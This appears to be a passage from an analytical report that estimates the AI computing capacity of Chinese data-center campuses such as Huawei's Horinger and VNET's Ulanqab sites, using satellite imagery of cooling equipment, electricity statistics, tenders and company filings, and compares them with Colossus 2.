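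### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei's campus has three zones, West, South and North, and satellite images show that builders demolished villages to make room for it. The zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings, but Cottier and Bye count only those in the West and South. In an image from August 18, 2026, one building in the North zone had three cooling towers and several small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor had no visible cooling equipment. Two buildings in the South zone had many more cooling towers and chillers. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so with so little cooling, the northern buildings are unlikely to house powerful AI chips. The cooling units had not changed for at least six months, so Huawei doesn't seem to have been partway through installing them.

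That leaves four apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South. Their combined IT power is 286 MW under the cooling model, or about 216 MW after adjusting for the district's 76 percent rack occupancy.

A finished building may still be idle, so Cottier and Bye also look for signs of operation. Water vapor above a cooling tower suggests the tower is removing heat. Spinning fans leave colored "ghosts" in an image because the satellite's camera records different colors at slightly different moments, and the blades move in between. Parked cars show that people are working in the building, but not that its servers are on.

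The evidence for each building comes from Epoch AI's database entry. The power and computing figures are differences between its running totals, after the adjustment for empty racks.

| Building | IT power | H100e | Signs of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 (West) | 42 MW | 19,000 | Moving fans in June 2025, vapor in March 2026 |
| Building 4 (South) | 45 MW | 22,000 | Moving fans and parked cars in May 2026 |
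| Building 5 (South) | 83 MW | 40,000 | Moving fans in August 2026 |
| Building 2 (West) | 46 MW | 23,000 | None yet; Epoch AI expects it to start in December 2026 |

The first three buildings account for the 170 MW that Epoch AI considers operational. In the images of Buildings 4 and 5, only some of the fans showed ghosts. At Meta's Eagle Mountain site in Utah, Epoch AI took movement in a few fans as a sign of testing and waited another 90 days before counting the buildings, according to Globaïa's copy. The difference in treatment is reasonable because construction was still under way at Eagle Mountain, while the Horinger buildings were structurally complete. But if the August image of Building 5 also captured a test, the campus had about 41,000 H100e running then, half of Epoch AI's estimate.

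Motionless fans are just as hard to interpret. In May 2026, a drone video of a New York State data center leased to the Emirati company Core42 showed no movement in one building's cooling fans, although the developer had announced in February that part of the building was operational. Epoch AI kept counting it despite the video. Outsiders would find it hard to fly a drone over a Huawei campus to settle a similar question.

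Cottier and Bye estimate which chips are in the three running buildings by assuming that Huawei installs chips four months after their sale. Building 1 opened in June 2025, when the 910C was replacing the 910B, so they assume it holds both and the other two hold only 910Cs. They estimate a total of about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or around 1,500 watts of IT power per chip. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs contribute about 80,000 H100e, and the 910Bs add two or three thousand. Cottier and Bye report a total of 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

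This assumes that the four buildings contain only AI servers. Huawei's documentation partly supports the assumption, describing the campus as equipped with "hypernode" servers, which Huawei designed mainly for training and running large models. Cottier and Bye conclude that a large portion of the campus specializes in AI, but they think the campus probably serves many kinds of users. Any ordinary servers in the buildings would lower the estimate.

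The number of chips is plausible, because the campus would have used about 11 percent of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. The comparison can't confirm the type of chip, though, because Cottier and Bye chose the type using the same sales estimates.

### Which step adds the most uncertainty

Epoch AI's revisions show how unstable an estimate for one campus can be. In its early September 2026 dataset, Epoch estimated Horinger's computing capacity at the equivalent of 117,000 H100s, based on 155,000 910Cs and 242 MW in four operational buildings. By November, Epoch had lowered the estimate by 31 percent.

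The main change was in the start dates. The earlier version assumed that each building began operating three months after its structure was complete. For Buildings 1 and 5, this gave nearly the same dates as the later images. For Building 4, it gave July 2025, at least eight months too early, since the building still had a crane over it in March 2026. For Building 2, it gave February 2026, ten months before the date Epoch AI now expects.

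The table shows what would happen to the 81,000 H100e if one assumption were wrong and the rest were right.

| Changed assumption | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|
| The cooling model is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction | 58,000–113,000 H100e |
| Racks are 40 percent full, or completely full | 43,000–107,000 H100e |
| Building 5 is not yet running, or Building 2 already is | 41,000–104,000 H100e |
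| Each chip needs 15 percent less power | about 95,000 H100e |
| The chips are Nvidia B200s and B300s | about 200,000 H100e |

The result would change most if the campus used Nvidia chips, but Huawei is unlikely to fill its flagship campus with a competitor's product. Uncertainty about start dates tends to shrink with time, since a few more images usually settle whether a building is running. Images will not show how many racks inside are empty, so Epoch AI relies on an average for the whole district, which includes other companies' data centers. The 40 percent in the table is a realistic low case, because the Beijing industry association that Hanso cites found 34 to 41 percent in three western clusters.

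Occupancy is therefore the weakest step on the low side of the estimate. It matters less than the cooling model on the high side, because racks cannot be more than full. This fits the lopsided published interval, whose lower end is less than half of the central estimate and whose upper end is about 1.7 times as high. If the cooling model's proportional errors follow a bell curve, a model that is within a factor of 1.4 in 80 percent of cases is within a factor of about 1.5 in 90 percent. Cooling alone would then give a 90 percent range of roughly 53,000 to 125,000 H100e. That range covers most of the upper half of Cottier and Bye's interval but leaves much of the lower half to be explained by other causes, such as empty racks.

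Forecasts for the campus require more guesswork. Epoch AI expects Building 6, which was under construction in August 2026, to open in February 2028. It based this date on the average of two construction times. The earlier Horinger buildings took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and a similar building on Huawei's campus in Wuhu took an estimated 550 days. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerator cards and will use Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI assumes these will be the 950DT model and again assumes they will fill only 76 percent of the capacity. On its figures, the building would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, which is much less computing per megawatt than the buildings with 910Cs provide, so an observer who projected the campus's computing capacity from its power alone would overestimate it.

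### VNET's campus in Ulanqab

VNET's campus in Ulanqab may be larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that its four operational buildings have 221 MW of IT power and contain Ascend 910C chips equivalent to 123,000 H100s. Workers began clearing the land in March 2024, and nine buildings were under construction by August 2025. Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 700 MW and the equivalent of 388,000 H100s by September 2027.

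Epoch AI's start dates for Ulanqab assume that a building begins operating three months after its structure is complete, which proved wrong for two buildings at Horinger. Building 1 was structurally complete in April 2025, so Epoch AI estimates that it started in July. It puts the start of Buildings 2 and 5 in November and Building 4 in December. Epoch AI describes all four as operational in an image from March 2026 but, unlike in its Horinger entry, mentions no vapor, moving fans or parked cars. Building 4 at Horinger started operating about a year after its structure was complete. With a similar delay, the last of the four Ulanqab buildings would have started in the fall of 2026. The current total could therefore be right even if the dates are wrong by most of a year.

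Epoch AI's figure for Ulanqab is 52 percent higher than its figure for Horinger. Cottier and Bye nevertheless write that the VNET campus will probably "match or slightly exceed" Horinger. This fits the power estimates before the adjustment for empty racks, which are about 224 MW for Horinger's three running buildings and 221 MW for VNET. Epoch AI doesn't seem to have made that adjustment for VNET. If VNET's racks were also 76 percent full, its campus would have 168 MW and about 93,000 H100e.

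The two estimates also differ in computing per megawatt, even though both assume the 910C. The figure is 557 H100e per megawatt for VNET's campus and 476 for Horinger. The older 910Bs in Horinger's first building explain very little of this difference, because the two buildings with only 910Cs average about 484. Empty racks don't explain it either, since they reduce the power and the number of chips by the same proportion.

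The remaining difference is in the power that Epoch AI allows for each chip. In the September data, Horinger's 910Cs had about 1,560 watts each, including the surrounding equipment, while VNET's figures imply about 1,360. The most likely explanation seems to be an inconsistency between the two calculations. The ratio between them is close to 1.14, the factor Epoch AI normally applies for computing equipment outside the servers, so one calculation may include that equipment and the other leave it out. It is also possible that the 910C needs less power in Ulanqab, perhaps because VNET uses different servers or networking.

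With the occupancy rate and power per chip assumed for Horinger, VNET's estimate falls from 123,000 H100e to about 82,000, practically equal to Horinger's. VNET's apparent lead of 42,000 H100e therefore comes almost entirely from Epoch AI's different assumptions about two sites that look about the same size from above.

The type of chip is less certain here than at Horinger. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as both the owner of the chips and the user of the campus, but labels both roles "speculative." Epoch AI assumed the chips were 910Cs because of what was available at the time, but ByteDance or another tenant could have installed H20s instead. At the ratio Epoch AI uses for Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei, 221 MW of H20s would provide only about 42,000 H100e. Smuggled Blackwell chips would provide around 260,000 H100e, although nobody has reported that many smuggled chips in one place in Inner Mongolia.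 If the chips are 910Cs, the campus has about 162,000 of them, and the two campuses together hold 29 percent of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026.

VNET has described the campus as oriented toward large language models and said that it handles training-related requests, so the buildings probably hold AI chips of some kind.

Based on the start dates, Epoch AI puts the capacity running in mid-May 2026 at 41,000 H100e in Horinger and 123,000 in Ulanqab. Together, these make up 59 percent of Inner Mongolia's official total for that month. With the lower figure for VNET, the share falls to 44 percent.

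### Huawei's campus in Wuhu

Cottier and Bye searched China's major data-center hubs for other large sites and reviewed several leading candidates in depth. Apart from VNET's campus, they found only one that was likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. It also belongs to Huawei and is in Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui.

If Wuhu also has at least 81,000 H100e, the Huawei site that has drawn the most attention would not be the company's largest. The search can show that Horinger is one of the largest campuses Epoch AI knows of, but it could have missed a large site that nobody had reported or one with unusual cooling.

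### The comparison with Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye's main finding is that Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists the American site at 1.11 million H100e as of August 2026.

| | Huawei Horinger | VNET Ulanqab | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 221 MW | 946 MW |
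| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100e | 123,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e |
| H100e per megawatt | 476 | 557 | 1,175 |
| Chips | Ascend 910C, some 910B | Ascend 910C | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Evidence for the chips | Sales estimates | Chip availability | Company filing |

Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site because it has 5.6 times as much IT power and gets about 2.5 times as much computing out of each megawatt. The difference in efficiency agrees with an earlier analysis, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), which found that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 performs 2.6 times as many operations per watt as Huawei's system of 384 linked 910Cs. China can partly make up for the lower efficiency by building more power plants and larger campuses, but Huawei has not come close to the required scale at Horinger.

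The figure for Colossus 2 is much firmer than the one for Horinger because SpaceX's filing for its stock offering gives the number of processors and the power of each cluster, for example about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW for the first. Epoch AI could then use satellite images as a check. In June 2026, the cooling equipment could support around 850 MW and the power supply around 900 MW, compared with the 946 MW of IT power that Epoch AI derived from the filing. The cooling estimate was about 10 percent low, well within the model's stated error.

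Nearly all of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the estimate for Horinger. Cottier and Bye put its capacity at 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or 3 to 13 percent of Colossus 2's capacity in August. They say Horinger has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity, which is probably right, but the top of their range is above a tenth.

The ratio also changes quickly. By late November, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, which lowers the ratio to 5.5 percent. Building 2 would raise Horinger to 104,000 H100e when it opens, which would bring the ratio back to 7 percent if Colossus 2 did not grow in the meantime.

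Comparing the largest sites is a poor way to measure the gap between the two countries, because an American company with one enormous campus and a Chinese company with chips in ten cities could have the same total computing power. Having chips in one place does help with training a very large model, because they can exchange data faster. But a site that Epoch AI lists as one data center may not have this advantage, since it groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them.

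### Chips, users and workloads

Cooling equipment shows how much heat a building can remove, but not how much its chips produce on an average day. Epoch AI says the data centers it covers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Analysts also can't tell from the cooling equipment whether the chips are Huawei's or Nvidia's, or whether the owner bought them legally, made them or smuggled them in, because a building with 100 MW of IT power has the same rooftop fans in each case.

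Identifying the user is harder still, because cloud companies often keep secret which customers rent the chips in a particular data center. A sign, land record or company announcement may reveal only who owns the building. The cooling model can also fail completely when tenants share a building. SpaceX's AI subsidiary occupies part of a data center in Atlanta, where the rooftop cooling also serves other tenants. Epoch AI could still estimate the subsidiary's share because documents submitted to the county's development authority listed 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 A100s. The satellite images showed only that the building had not changed.

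Satellite images do not show what the chips are doing. Epoch AI (2026) warns that a data center may not be devoted to a single training run, because operators can run many jobs in parallel or divide the building among several users. A campus training one large model may look the same as one answering millions of chatbot queries. At Horinger, the best evidence of how the chips are used is Huawei's description of its servers, which can handle both training and chatbot queries.

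## National and provincial electricity data

Running chips use electricity, so power records could help show how much of a data center is in use, which satellite images of cooling equipment cannot. Chinese authorities publish a lot of electricity data, but nearly all of it combines many sites and mixes AI with ordinary computing. The national total is too broad to test the official figure for AI capacity, but a figure for western Inner Mongolia sets a rough ceiling on that region's AI capacity. Neither is detailed enough to identify a single campus.

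### What the authorities publish

In May 2026 the National Energy Administration (NEA), which oversees China's power sector, announced that the country's computing centers used 170 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. Liao (2026), in *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*, reports that this was 1.6 percent of national consumption, which is consistent with the total of 10,368 TWh in China Information News (2026). The 170 TWh covers all computing centers, from AI campuses to buildings that store video.

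The NEA also publishes monthly electricity use for the "internet data services" industry (互联网数据服务). According to the NEA's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), this industry used 89.2 TWh from January to October 2026, up 40.8 percent on a year earlier. That growth rate implies 63.4 TWh for the same months of 2025, and about 78 TWh for the whole of 2025 if November and December were like October.

The agency's monthly series accounts for less than half of its annual total, probably because the monthly series sorts customers by industry. A data center owned by a bank or telecom carrier may count under banking or telecommunications, whereas the 170 TWh is supposed to include all computing centers, regardless of owner.

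Estimates for earlier years also disagree. CAICT's *中国绿色算力发展研究报告* (2024) put consumption in 2023 at 150 TWh, for 8.1 million standard racks in use. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) attributed 25 percent of the world's data-center electricity use in 2024 to China. Based on the IEA's world total of about 415 TWh, China's share was about 104 TWh, almost a third less than CAICT's figure for 2023.

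CAICT's figure implies an average of 2.1 kilowatts (kW) per rack in 2023. Dividing the NEA's 170 TWh by the 13.73 million racks that officials counted at the end of 2025 gives only 1.4 kW. Average power per rack should not have fallen by a third while operators were installing high-power AI servers, unless many of the new racks were empty or barely used. More probably, the two organizations counted different things, in which case the apparent growth of 20 TWh in two years is weak evidence of a real increase.

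Some of these totals may be calculated rather than measured. *人工智能发展下算力的电力需求测算方法研究* (Yang, Tian et al., 2024), from a Chinese government research institute, calculates data centers' electricity demand from the amount, type and efficiency of their computing capacity. If the NEA arrived at 170 TWh in a similar way, using that figure to check the official capacity would be circular. The monthly series probably comes from electricity meters, which would make it better evidence despite its narrower coverage.

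Forecasts vary even more. *推动算力与绿色电力融合发展* (Ding, 2025) relayed a prediction that China's data centers would use more than 400 TWh in 2030. A year later the NEA's forecast for 2030 was 800 TWh, and Yang and colleagues give a range of 800 to 1,500 TWh.

### Testing the national AI figure

Using 170 TWh in a year means an average draw of about 19 gigawatts (GW), which is believable for the whole industry. SemiAnalysis counts 24 GW of existing capacity. If that is IT power and the average PUE is 1.5, the computing equipment would be drawing an average of 54 percent of its maximum.

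The AI share is harder to find. Officials reported the equivalent of 1.61 million H100s at the end of 2025. Huawei's campus at Horinger needs about 2.1 kW of IT power per H100e, on Epoch AI's estimates. If the whole country's AI chips were equally efficient, had a PUE of 1.34 and ran flat out all year, they would use:

1.61 million H100e × 2.1 kW × 1.34 ≈ 4.5 GW

4.5 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 40 TWh

This 40 TWh is 23 percent of the national total, but the true share in 2025 was probably much lower. China had only half as much AI capacity in the middle of the year, which would lower the figure to about 20 TWh. The chips also don't all run at full load. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) found that load varied widely between AI facilities and that those led by local governments or state investors in particular needed to become more useful. The estimate also depends on the type of chip. With hardware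 as efficient as that at Colossus 2, the 40 TWh would fall to about 16 TWh.

The PUE affects the result less. A government plan on gov.cn aimed to bring the national average PUE below 1.5 by the end of 2025, and using 1.5 instead of 1.34 raises the result only to 44 TWh.

If officials had overstated AI capacity by a factor of two, AI data centers would have used about 10 TWh in 2025 instead of 20. The difference is 6 percent of the national data-center total of 170 TWh, and less than a quarter of the gap between CAICT's estimate for 2023 and the IEA's for 2024. The national total therefore can't confirm or refute the official capacity.

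Growth in the monthly series is a tighter test because it excludes the large existing load. Official AI capacity grew by the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s between June 2025 and June 2026. If it ran at full load on Horinger-like hardware, this added capacity would use about 3.0 TWh in a 31-day month. China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026) gives 9.9 TWh for internet data services in July 2026, up 40.1 percent, or 2.8 TWh.

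If the new chips ran at 60 to 80 percent of full power, which Epoch AI considers typical, they would use 1.8 to 2.4 TWh, leaving some of the increase for ordinary computing. The official growth is therefore plausible. Twice as many chips of the same kind would be inconsistent with the official figure unless many were idle or in data centers counted under another industry. A much smaller AI build-out would also be consistent with it, since growth in ordinary cloud services could account for the rest of the increase.

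The match was worse in the autumn. China Youth Daily's *算力用电年均新增一千亿度以上，怎么接住？* (2026) puts AI capacity at 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September, 407 more than in June. The additional chips would use up to 0.9 TWh a month, but internet data services used 9.9 TWh in October, the same as in July. Cooler weather could have offset an increase of that size, because a fall in the average PUE from 1.5 to 1.35 would save about 1 TWh a month. Many of the new chips may also not have been running yet.

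### Provincial and local figures

There is no uniform provincial series for data centers. Local officials and grid companies release figures for different areas, periods and categories, often in news stories about economic progress.

| Area and category | Period | Electricity | Growth on a year earlier | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, all computing centers | 2025 | 170 TWh | – | 19.4 GW |
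| China, internet data services | January–October 2026 | 89.2 TWh | 40.8% | 12.2 GW |
| Western Inner Mongolia grid, computing industry | January–June 2026 | 4.8 TWh | 79% | 1.1 GW |
| Gui'an New Area, Guizhou, data centers | January–October 2026 | 3.37 TWh | 41.4% | 0.46 GW |
| Shenzhen, data centers | May 1–27, 2026 | 0.27 TWh | 20.1% | 0.42 GW |

The Inner Mongolian figure, from *算力规模全国第一后* (Wang, 2026), is the most useful. *算力规模全国第一后* also reports that the region had 297 EFLOPS of AI capacity in mid-2026, equal to about 300,000 H100s. All of the region's reported computing capacity is in the Horinger New Area and the city of Ulanqab, which are both on the western grid. With hardware like Horinger's, 300,000 H100 equivalents at full power would use 3.7 TWh in six months, about three-quarters of what the grid's computing industry used. At 60 to 80 percent of full power, they would use 2.2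 to 2.9 TWh.

The region's claim therefore fits the electricity data. If AI chips like Huawei's had used all 4.8 TWh at full load, the region could have had about 390,000 H100e, so it is unlikely to have a large hidden stock of such chips unless they sit idle. The same electricity could run nearly a million H100e of Nvidia's newest chips, which need far less electricity for the same computing power.

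The electricity data are less helpful if the region has exaggerated how many AI chips it has. Ordinary servers provide only 6 percent of its computing capacity, but they may use a much larger share of the power because they perform far fewer operations per watt than AI chips. Wang says that 16 financial institutions have data centers in the Horinger New Area alone. Even with half the AI chips it claims, the region could have used 4.8 TWh if its ordinary servers were busy enough.

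Gansu's figures can't be tested this way. Gansu Daily's *从"新赛道"跃向"主赛道"* (2026) reports that computing capacity in the city of Qingyang, nearly all of it for AI, grew from 5 EFLOPS at the end of 2023 to 114 at the end of 2025 and more than 330 by December 2026. It also describes the operating data centers as running at full load. If they use hardware like Horinger's, they would draw about 0.94 GW and use 8.2 TWh a year. The capacity is spread over 11 buildings, which implies about 64 megawatts (MW) of IT power each. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's buildings at Horinger range from 42 to 83 MW, so Qingyang's claim is physically possible. But Gansu Daily gives only capacity, not the cluster's total electricity use, which would show whether the chips were running.

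The growth rates support the general picture of a shift to the west. Computing consumption on the western Inner Mongolia grid grew by 79 percent, while in the eastern province of Jiangsu internet data services grew by 23 percent in the year to October, according to CCTV News's *前10月全社会用电量同比增长3.7% 制造业不断向新而行* (2026). In Guangdong, in the south, 307 data centers used 18 percent more electricity in the first four months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Huanqiu's *算力用电创新高* (2026).

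### Whether one campus would stand out

The three buildings that Epoch AI considers operational at Horinger have an estimated 170 MW of IT power. With a PUE of 1.34, they would draw about 228 MW, or at most 2.0 TWh a year. By comparison, Xinhua's *呼和浩特绿色算力产业发展观察* (2026) says that a large data center uses several hundred million kilowatt-hours (several tenths of a TWh) a year.

The Huawei campus would still use only 0.2 percent of the electricity Inner Mongolia generates. Zheng (2026), in *1～10月份内蒙古经济向新向优*, gives the region's generation as 714 TWh for January to October, equivalent to about 857 TWh a year. Inner Mongolia sends much of its power to other provinces, but even if it kept only half, the campus would use under 0.5 percent of what remained. Generation also rose by 3 percent, or some 25 TWh a year, enough for a dozen campuses like Huawei's. Industry and construction used 90 percent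 of the electricity that Inner Mongolia's businesses consumed in the first half of the year, according to Science and Technology Daily's *新兴产业增势强劲* (2026).

Huawei's campus would be much larger relative to the computing industry alone. Its 2.0 TWh is about a fifth of what that industry would use in a year on the western grid at the rate of early 2026. But outsiders can see only the industry's total consumption. A new building with 45 MW of IT power would add at most 0.26 TWh to that total over six months, while dozens of companies contributed to its rise of 2.1 TWh in a year.

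The same problem affects VNET's campus in Ulanqab. If its four buildings were all running by the end of 2025, as Epoch AI assumes, they could have used 1.3 TWh in the first half of 2026, which would account for about 60 percent of the industry's growth on the western grid. Other companies' new data centers could account for that growth equally well.

A new campus is easier to notice in electricity data that cover a smaller area. Data centers in the Gui'an New Area, a development zone in Guizhou, drew an average of 460 MW between January and October. If a campus the size of Huawei's at Horinger started running there at full power, data-center consumption in the zone would rise by about half.

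### What distorts the figures

Growth figures vary with the industry category, even within one region. Science and Technology Daily reports that an index of electricity use by Inner Mongolia's information and software industry rose 57 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with Wang's 79 percent for the computing industry on the western grid. The information industry presumably includes phone networks and software offices, which grow more slowly than data centers. The index also covers the whole region, not just the west. Neither figure isolates AI computing, so an analyst using either one to estimate its growth would have to guess how much other electricity use to subtract.

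Another difficulty is that a grid company's sales figures could miss the electricity some data centers now get from their own wind and solar farms, though national consumption statistics may include it. China's energy plan for 2026–2030 promotes "green direct connection" (绿电直连), in which a private line runs from the power plant to the user. Ma notes that the previous plan never mentioned it. The first such project for a data center began operating in Ulanqab in July 2025. China Youth Daily reports that it has 300 MW of wind and solar capacity, with batteries, and will supply the site with more than 0.8 TWh a year. An omission of 0.8 TWh would equal 8 percent of the western grid's annual computing load.

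The effect is probably small for now. China Youth Daily reported that local governments had approved 12 direct-connection projects for computing by the end of September. A "dedicated" power plant also doesn't always bypass the grid. Gansu is building a 2 GW wind and solar complex for the Qingyang data centers, and its electricity first travels over a 330-kilovolt line to a large public substation, according to Gansu Daily's *"专属绿色电厂"是怎样建成的？* (2026). The grid operator can measure it there.

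Data centers can also receive electricity that their servers never use. Chinese media have reported that some developers obtained subsidized power for AI data centers and resold it at a profit. Such resale would inflate any total based on the electricity a site bought. It would not affect readings taken at the servers, but outsiders don't have those readings.

### More detailed data

Chinese grid companies have much better data than they publish. Huanqiu's figures for Shenzhen covered the first 27 days of May, appeared within days of the end of the month, and included an 85 percent rise in data-center consumption in a single district, Guangming. In August 2026, when demand was straining the grid in northern Hebei, the operator asked local data centers to cut their load. Eleven of them freed more than 100 MW in under ten minutes, according to China Youth Daily. To manage this, the operator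 has to know which customers are data centers and track their consumption almost in real time.

Monthly data for a county or development zone would help date the opening of individual buildings. The Horinger New Area reports 143 EFLOPS of AI capacity, which would draw about 0.4 GW on Huawei-like hardware at full load. A new building with 45 MW of IT power would add 60 MW, or roughly 15 percent, which would probably be visible. Such data might have corrected Epoch AI's early start dates for Horinger sooner. However, it wouldn't show whether an increase came from Huawei's buildings or its neighbors', since the zone contains 62 computing centers.

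Readings from a campus's own substation would solve that problem and replace the satellite estimate's assumption about how many racks are full. If the substation supplied an average of 100 MW instead of the expected 228, analysts would know that many racks were empty or many servers idle, but might not know which.

Hourly readings could suggest what the chips were doing. A long training run tends to need steady power day and night, whereas demand from people using chatbots rises and falls with their waking hours. Readings from a campus that handles both training and chatbots would be hard to interpret. Even perfect electricity data would not distinguish Huawei's chips from smuggled Nvidia ones.

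Outsiders have no regular access to this data and depend on what officials choose to release. In the United States, by contrast, most states require utilities to publish plans every two or three years that forecast electricity demand and explain how they will meet it, typically over 20 years. Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025) warn in *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* that analysts who rely on similar data for China may overestimate how transparent its market is. They also note that the Chinese state can build infrastructure that market data would not predict, as it did when it ordered long-distance power lines to the east and made eastern provinces take the electricity.

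## Tenders, project approvals and company filings

Developers of Chinese data centers register their plans, environmental officials review them, public bodies invite bids for servers, and listed companies announce contracts to their shareholders. These documents sometimes identify the chips, the buyer and the price, which satellite images and electricity data can't do. But most date from before any chips were installed. In four places with figures for both plans and operations, the amount running was 7 to 17 percent of the amount planned.

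### What each document proves

| Document, in rough order | Good evidence of | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Project registration (备案) | Intent, location, claimed size | Money, customers, chips |
| Energy and environmental reviews | A specific site and its power supply | Whether anyone builds it |
| Tender | The buyer's specifications | Whether anyone can supply them |
| Award notice | A supplier and a price | Delivery |
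| Completion filing | A finished building | The equipment inside |
| Listed-company disclosure | A plan, a contract or a delivery, depending on the wording | Often the chip model and the site |

A company registers a project with the local authorities before building it, and supplies the location, size and planned investment itself. It doesn't need financing or chips at that point. In Tuoli, a county in northwestern Xinjiang, 22 companies had registered 75,000 petaflops of computing capacity by early 2026, but only 12,500 were switched on, a county official told Xinjiang Daily.

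The reviews that follow are more useful for finding a site. In 2025 the authorities in Hami, in eastern Xinjiang, issued an environmental approval for the power supply of a computing park. It gives the coordinates of a 50 MW solar farm to a fraction of an arcsecond, along with the battery capacity, the investment (208 million yuan) and the length of the line to the park's substation (11.2 kilometers). An analyst could therefore search for the park within about 11 kilometers of the solar farm. The substation runs at 35 kilovolts, which usually means a load of tens of megawatts, not hundreds. The approval does not prove that anyone has built the solar farm or the park.

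Officials also list sites that already use power. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), a notice of energy inspections, covers computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks and lists the sites due for inspection in an annex. Such a list can show that a large data center exists, but not whether it holds AI chips.

Tenders describe the hardware more directly. One from Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, covers AI servers, ordinary servers and network switches, and the winner must buy, install and test everything before handing it over. The buyer bases its request partly on the needs of "potential" customers, so even a detailed tender for servers doesn't prove that anyone has agreed to use them.

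A request for maintenance can be better evidence than the original order. Another Longgang company sought a contractor to maintain a computing cluster that it had already built and was about to accept from its suppliers. The cluster is meant to serve AI companies in Longgang, but the maintenance work is hundreds of kilometers away in the Gui'an New Area in Guizhou, so anyone who located the cluster by its owner's address would put it in the wrong province.

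Delivery becomes more likely once a public buyer announces a winner. Reuters' *Tech war*, a 2024 investigation of restricted chips in Chinese tenders, explains that state-linked buyers must check that a supplier can fulfill the order before announcing the award. Reuters therefore counted only tenders with a winner. A supplier can still fail to deliver after passing this check.

A completion filing is evidence that a building is finished, and Epoch AI used one to narrow down the likely start date of the fourth AI building at Horinger. Satellite images showed the building structurally complete on June 7, 2026, and little construction activity left by August 18. Adding the usual three months for installing servers to those dates would put the start of operations anywhere between early September and mid-November. Epoch AI instead added the three months to the filing date, around September 23,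 and estimated a start date of December 22.

Listed companies have to disclose major contracts and investments, but these disclosures range from ambitions to finished deliveries. In April 2026 the solar developer Jinko Power announced a 24.5 billion yuan ($3.6 billion) computing center with 1 GW of IT power in Zhongwei, Ningxia. Its shares rose about 40 percent in a week, according to Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026). The budget is $3.6 million per megawatt, compared with about $38 million in Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger, which includes the chips. Jinko's budget might cover buildings and power equipment, but it can't also cover a gigawatt of AI chips.

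A signed contract is firmer evidence than that, but it can still be signed before the hardware is in place. Hec Technology, a maker of electronic materials in Guangdong, set up a computing subsidiary in April 2026. Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal* (2026) reports that by July the subsidiary had signed three contracts worth more than 10 billion yuan each, the latest for up to 15 billion. Under the second contract, Hec has to buy, test and deploy the servers, and its operating service begins only after the client accepts them, according to Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Pens Second Big AI Computing Services Deal* (2026). A later disclosure of revenue from the service would be much better evidence that the servers exist.

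### Bloomberg's investigation in Xinjiang

The best-known use of these documents is a July 2025 Bloomberg investigation led by the data reporter Andy Lin. The team read investment approvals, tenders and company filings from western China and found that local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai had approved 39 data centers in the last quarter of 2024. The data centers' developers wanted to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, neither of which the United States had licensed for sale to China. About 70 percent of the computing power was to go into a single compound in Yiwu, a county in Hami. Tom's Hardware converts that share to around 80,500 chips.

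By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won tenders to provide AI computing, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. An employee of one of the largest investors in Yiwu told Bloomberg that DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies had expressed interest. The investor planned to spend about 5 billion yuan there in 2025 and 2026.

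Another Bloomberg reporter, James Mayger, visited the site. In Bloomberg's *China's Got Big Plans for AI* (2025), a podcast about the investigation, he describes a river valley that was very hard to reach. Construction was under way, but he couldn't establish what was inside the buildings. Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* reports that eight data-center operators in Yiwu ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then canceled. The Xinjiang government and MIIT didn't reply to questions.

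The documents contained no explanation of how the companies would get the chips, and Bloomberg found no evidence that China had gathered 115,000 of them or could do so. Its reporters spoke to more than ten people, including some familiar with US smuggling investigations and others involved in the Chinese black market. None of those familiar with the investigations had known about the construction in Xinjiang. They believed there were banned chips in China but knew of no smuggling network that could obtain more than 100,000 and bring them to one place.

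Two former senior officials of the Biden administration estimated that China had about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips. One of them said this was enough for only one medium-sized data center and was no cause for concern, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. Most of the people Bloomberg asked said the US government had no agreed estimate, and BIS didn't answer the reporters' request for one.

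Nvidia replied that smuggling is difficult because data centers are large and complex, and that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products. It argued that building a data center from smuggled older chips would make no business or engineering sense, especially when Huawei's chips were available locally.

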